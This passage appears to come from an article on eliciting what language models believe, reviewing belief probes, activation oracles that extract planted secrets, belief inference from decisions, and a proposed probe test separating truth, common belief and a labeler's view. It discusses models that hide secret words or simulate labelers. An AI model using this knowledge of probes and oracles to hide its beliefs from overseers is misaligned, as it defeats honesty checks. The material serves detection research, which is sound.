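Other experiments deliberately look for a representation of someone else's belief. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories in which a character may or may not notice a change. In one story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and trained probes on its activations to predict whether the statement was true and whether the character would believe it.

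They probed each of the model's *attention heads*, the components that move information between positions in a text. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80 percent accurate. For some heads, a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

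Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of selected heads in the direction that represents "Noor believes this, but it is false". When characters had missed the change, the model's accuracy on questions about their beliefs rose from 33 to 66 percent, but random pushes had no effect. Accuracy fell from 95 to 85 percent when the characters had seen the change, partly because the model gave more answers in the wrong format. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it answers such questions.

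The researchers could separate the two beliefs because the stories included cases where they differed, and both could be labeled. Each story also states that someone swapped the milk, so what the researchers call the model's own belief could be a record of what the text says. In the vault example, however, no sentence reports the theft. Unlike the characters in the stories, the labeler is outside the text, and the model has to infer the labeler's opinion from its training.

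### Asking a model about activations

*Activation oracles* extend LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, gave them more varied training, so that researchers wouldn't need a new tool for each kind of question. At a placeholder in the oracle's prompt, the researchers add the other model's activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h, scaled to the same length:

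h(new) = h + |h| × v / |v|.

The oracles learned to interpret these vectors from about a million training examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about a chatbot's hidden instructions. In others, it answered questions about properties of a text or predicted the words just before or after the activations. Predicting words requires no labeler because the text contains the answer, but questions about properties, such as "Is this statement true?", do require one.

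Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that hinted at a secret word without stating it. The oracles named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that read activations. In another test, they fine-tuned models on invented biographies, then gave the models only a person's name. Oracles for open-weight models correctly answered about 14 percent of questions about that person's tastes and background, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80 percent of such questions when asked directly. The prompts did not contain the answers, so the oracles must have extracted some information that came from the models' weights.

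The oracles also often guess wrong, and because nobody trained them to express uncertainty, a wrong guess looks like a right one. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may also reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that text, which can look the same as reading what the model has concluded. In the vault example, such an oracle could reconstruct what the camera shows and report what a person would infer from it, which would make it a human simulator. The tests with secrets partly rule this out, but the researchers had planted every secret and knew what it was, so no oracle had to choose between a truth and a labeler's mistake about it.

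*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injected signal. It predicts that the largest gains will come from improving the task that needs no labels. Improving that task would also make the oracle less dependent on labelers, though an oracle that learns to predict human text still has to learn what people believe.

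### Beliefs inferred from decisions

Researchers who find a direction in a model's activations need independent evidence that it represents a belief. One of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards is that the model uses the direction. The model's behavior across many different requests can provide such evidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases each in kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and predictions of social science experiments. For each case, they asked for 16 outputs, including a stated probability, bets at various odds, and decisions with different penalties for each kind of error.

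They then fitted a single number z between 0 and 1 to each case and tested whether it could predict outputs they had held back. For a yes-or-no decision, they assumed

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z,

where β is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. If a bet gains four points when an event happens and loses one when it doesn't, a model that maximizes expected points should accept whenever z exceeds 20 percent.

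For the most capable models, z ranked held-out outputs correctly in 80 to 95 percent of comparisons. Weaker models were much less predictable. In the best models, a single stated probability provided more than 90 percent of the predictive power of z. This supports the common practice in honesty research of treating a model's neutral answer as its belief, at least for strong models on questions like these.

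The result doesn't establish whose belief z measures. A human simulator that bases all 16 outputs on the labeler's view of the vault would be perfectly coherent, and z would measure what the labeler thinks. A probe trained to predict z would have the same problem. The researchers studied only outputs, without a labeler to imitate, so they had no reason to separate the model's beliefs from a labeler's.

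Smolin and Wilder also found that beliefs shift while a model reasons. They had models reason about each case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in the answers for a case. A probe's reading from before the reasoning starts may differ from the final answer because the model has since changed its estimate, so not every such difference means the model is lying.

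### A test with three different answers

Most of these experiments compare the truth with one other belief (Alice's, Bob's or Noor's). A probe that does not reproduce Bob's mistakes could be tracking either the truth or what most people think. To tell these apart, researchers need questions on which the truth, common belief and the labeler's belief all differ.

Suppose the labelers check geography questions in an atlas from 1920. Many people would say that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The atlas gives Melbourne, where the country's parliament sat until 1927, and the correct answer is Canberra. A fourth option, such as Perth, would show how often a probe picks a wrong answer that neither the atlas nor a common mistake explains.

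Many probes handle only yes-or-no statements, and three beliefs can't all differ when there are two possible answers. A set of statements can still separate them. For statements that are true, the possible patterns are:

| Who is mistaken | Probe that follows the truth | Probe that follows common belief | Probe that follows the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | true | true | true |
| Most people | true | false | true |
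| The labeler | true | true | false |
| Both | true | false | false |

The second and third rows together are enough to tell the three probes apart. Bob's strange mistakes mainly provide examples of the third. Researchers should include false statements with the same patterns, so that a probe can't succeed by always outputting "true".

The researchers would first confirm that the model knows the correct answers. They would then fine-tune it on the labelers' verdicts, using only questions from the first row. They would train the probe on the same questions, because the vault's owner has no others with reliable labels. The prompts must not name the labelers or mention the atlas. A second version of the experiment would add enough of the labelers' mistakes to the fine-tuning data for the model to learn the pattern. The researchers would choose the layer and all other settings before looking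 at any question on which the beliefs differ.

They would then count how often the probe picked each kind of answer. Suppose the test had 300 four-choice questions like the one about Australia, and the probe picked the true answer in 240, the common one in 45, the labelers' in 10 and the remaining one in 5. It would mostly be tracking the truth, with some pull towards popular opinion. A test that compared the true answer only with the labelers' would have missed that pull. If the probe picked the labelers' answer 150 times in the second version, it would have stopped being useful just when the model had learned to predict its labelers. They could then run an interchange intervention to check whether the model uses what the probe found.
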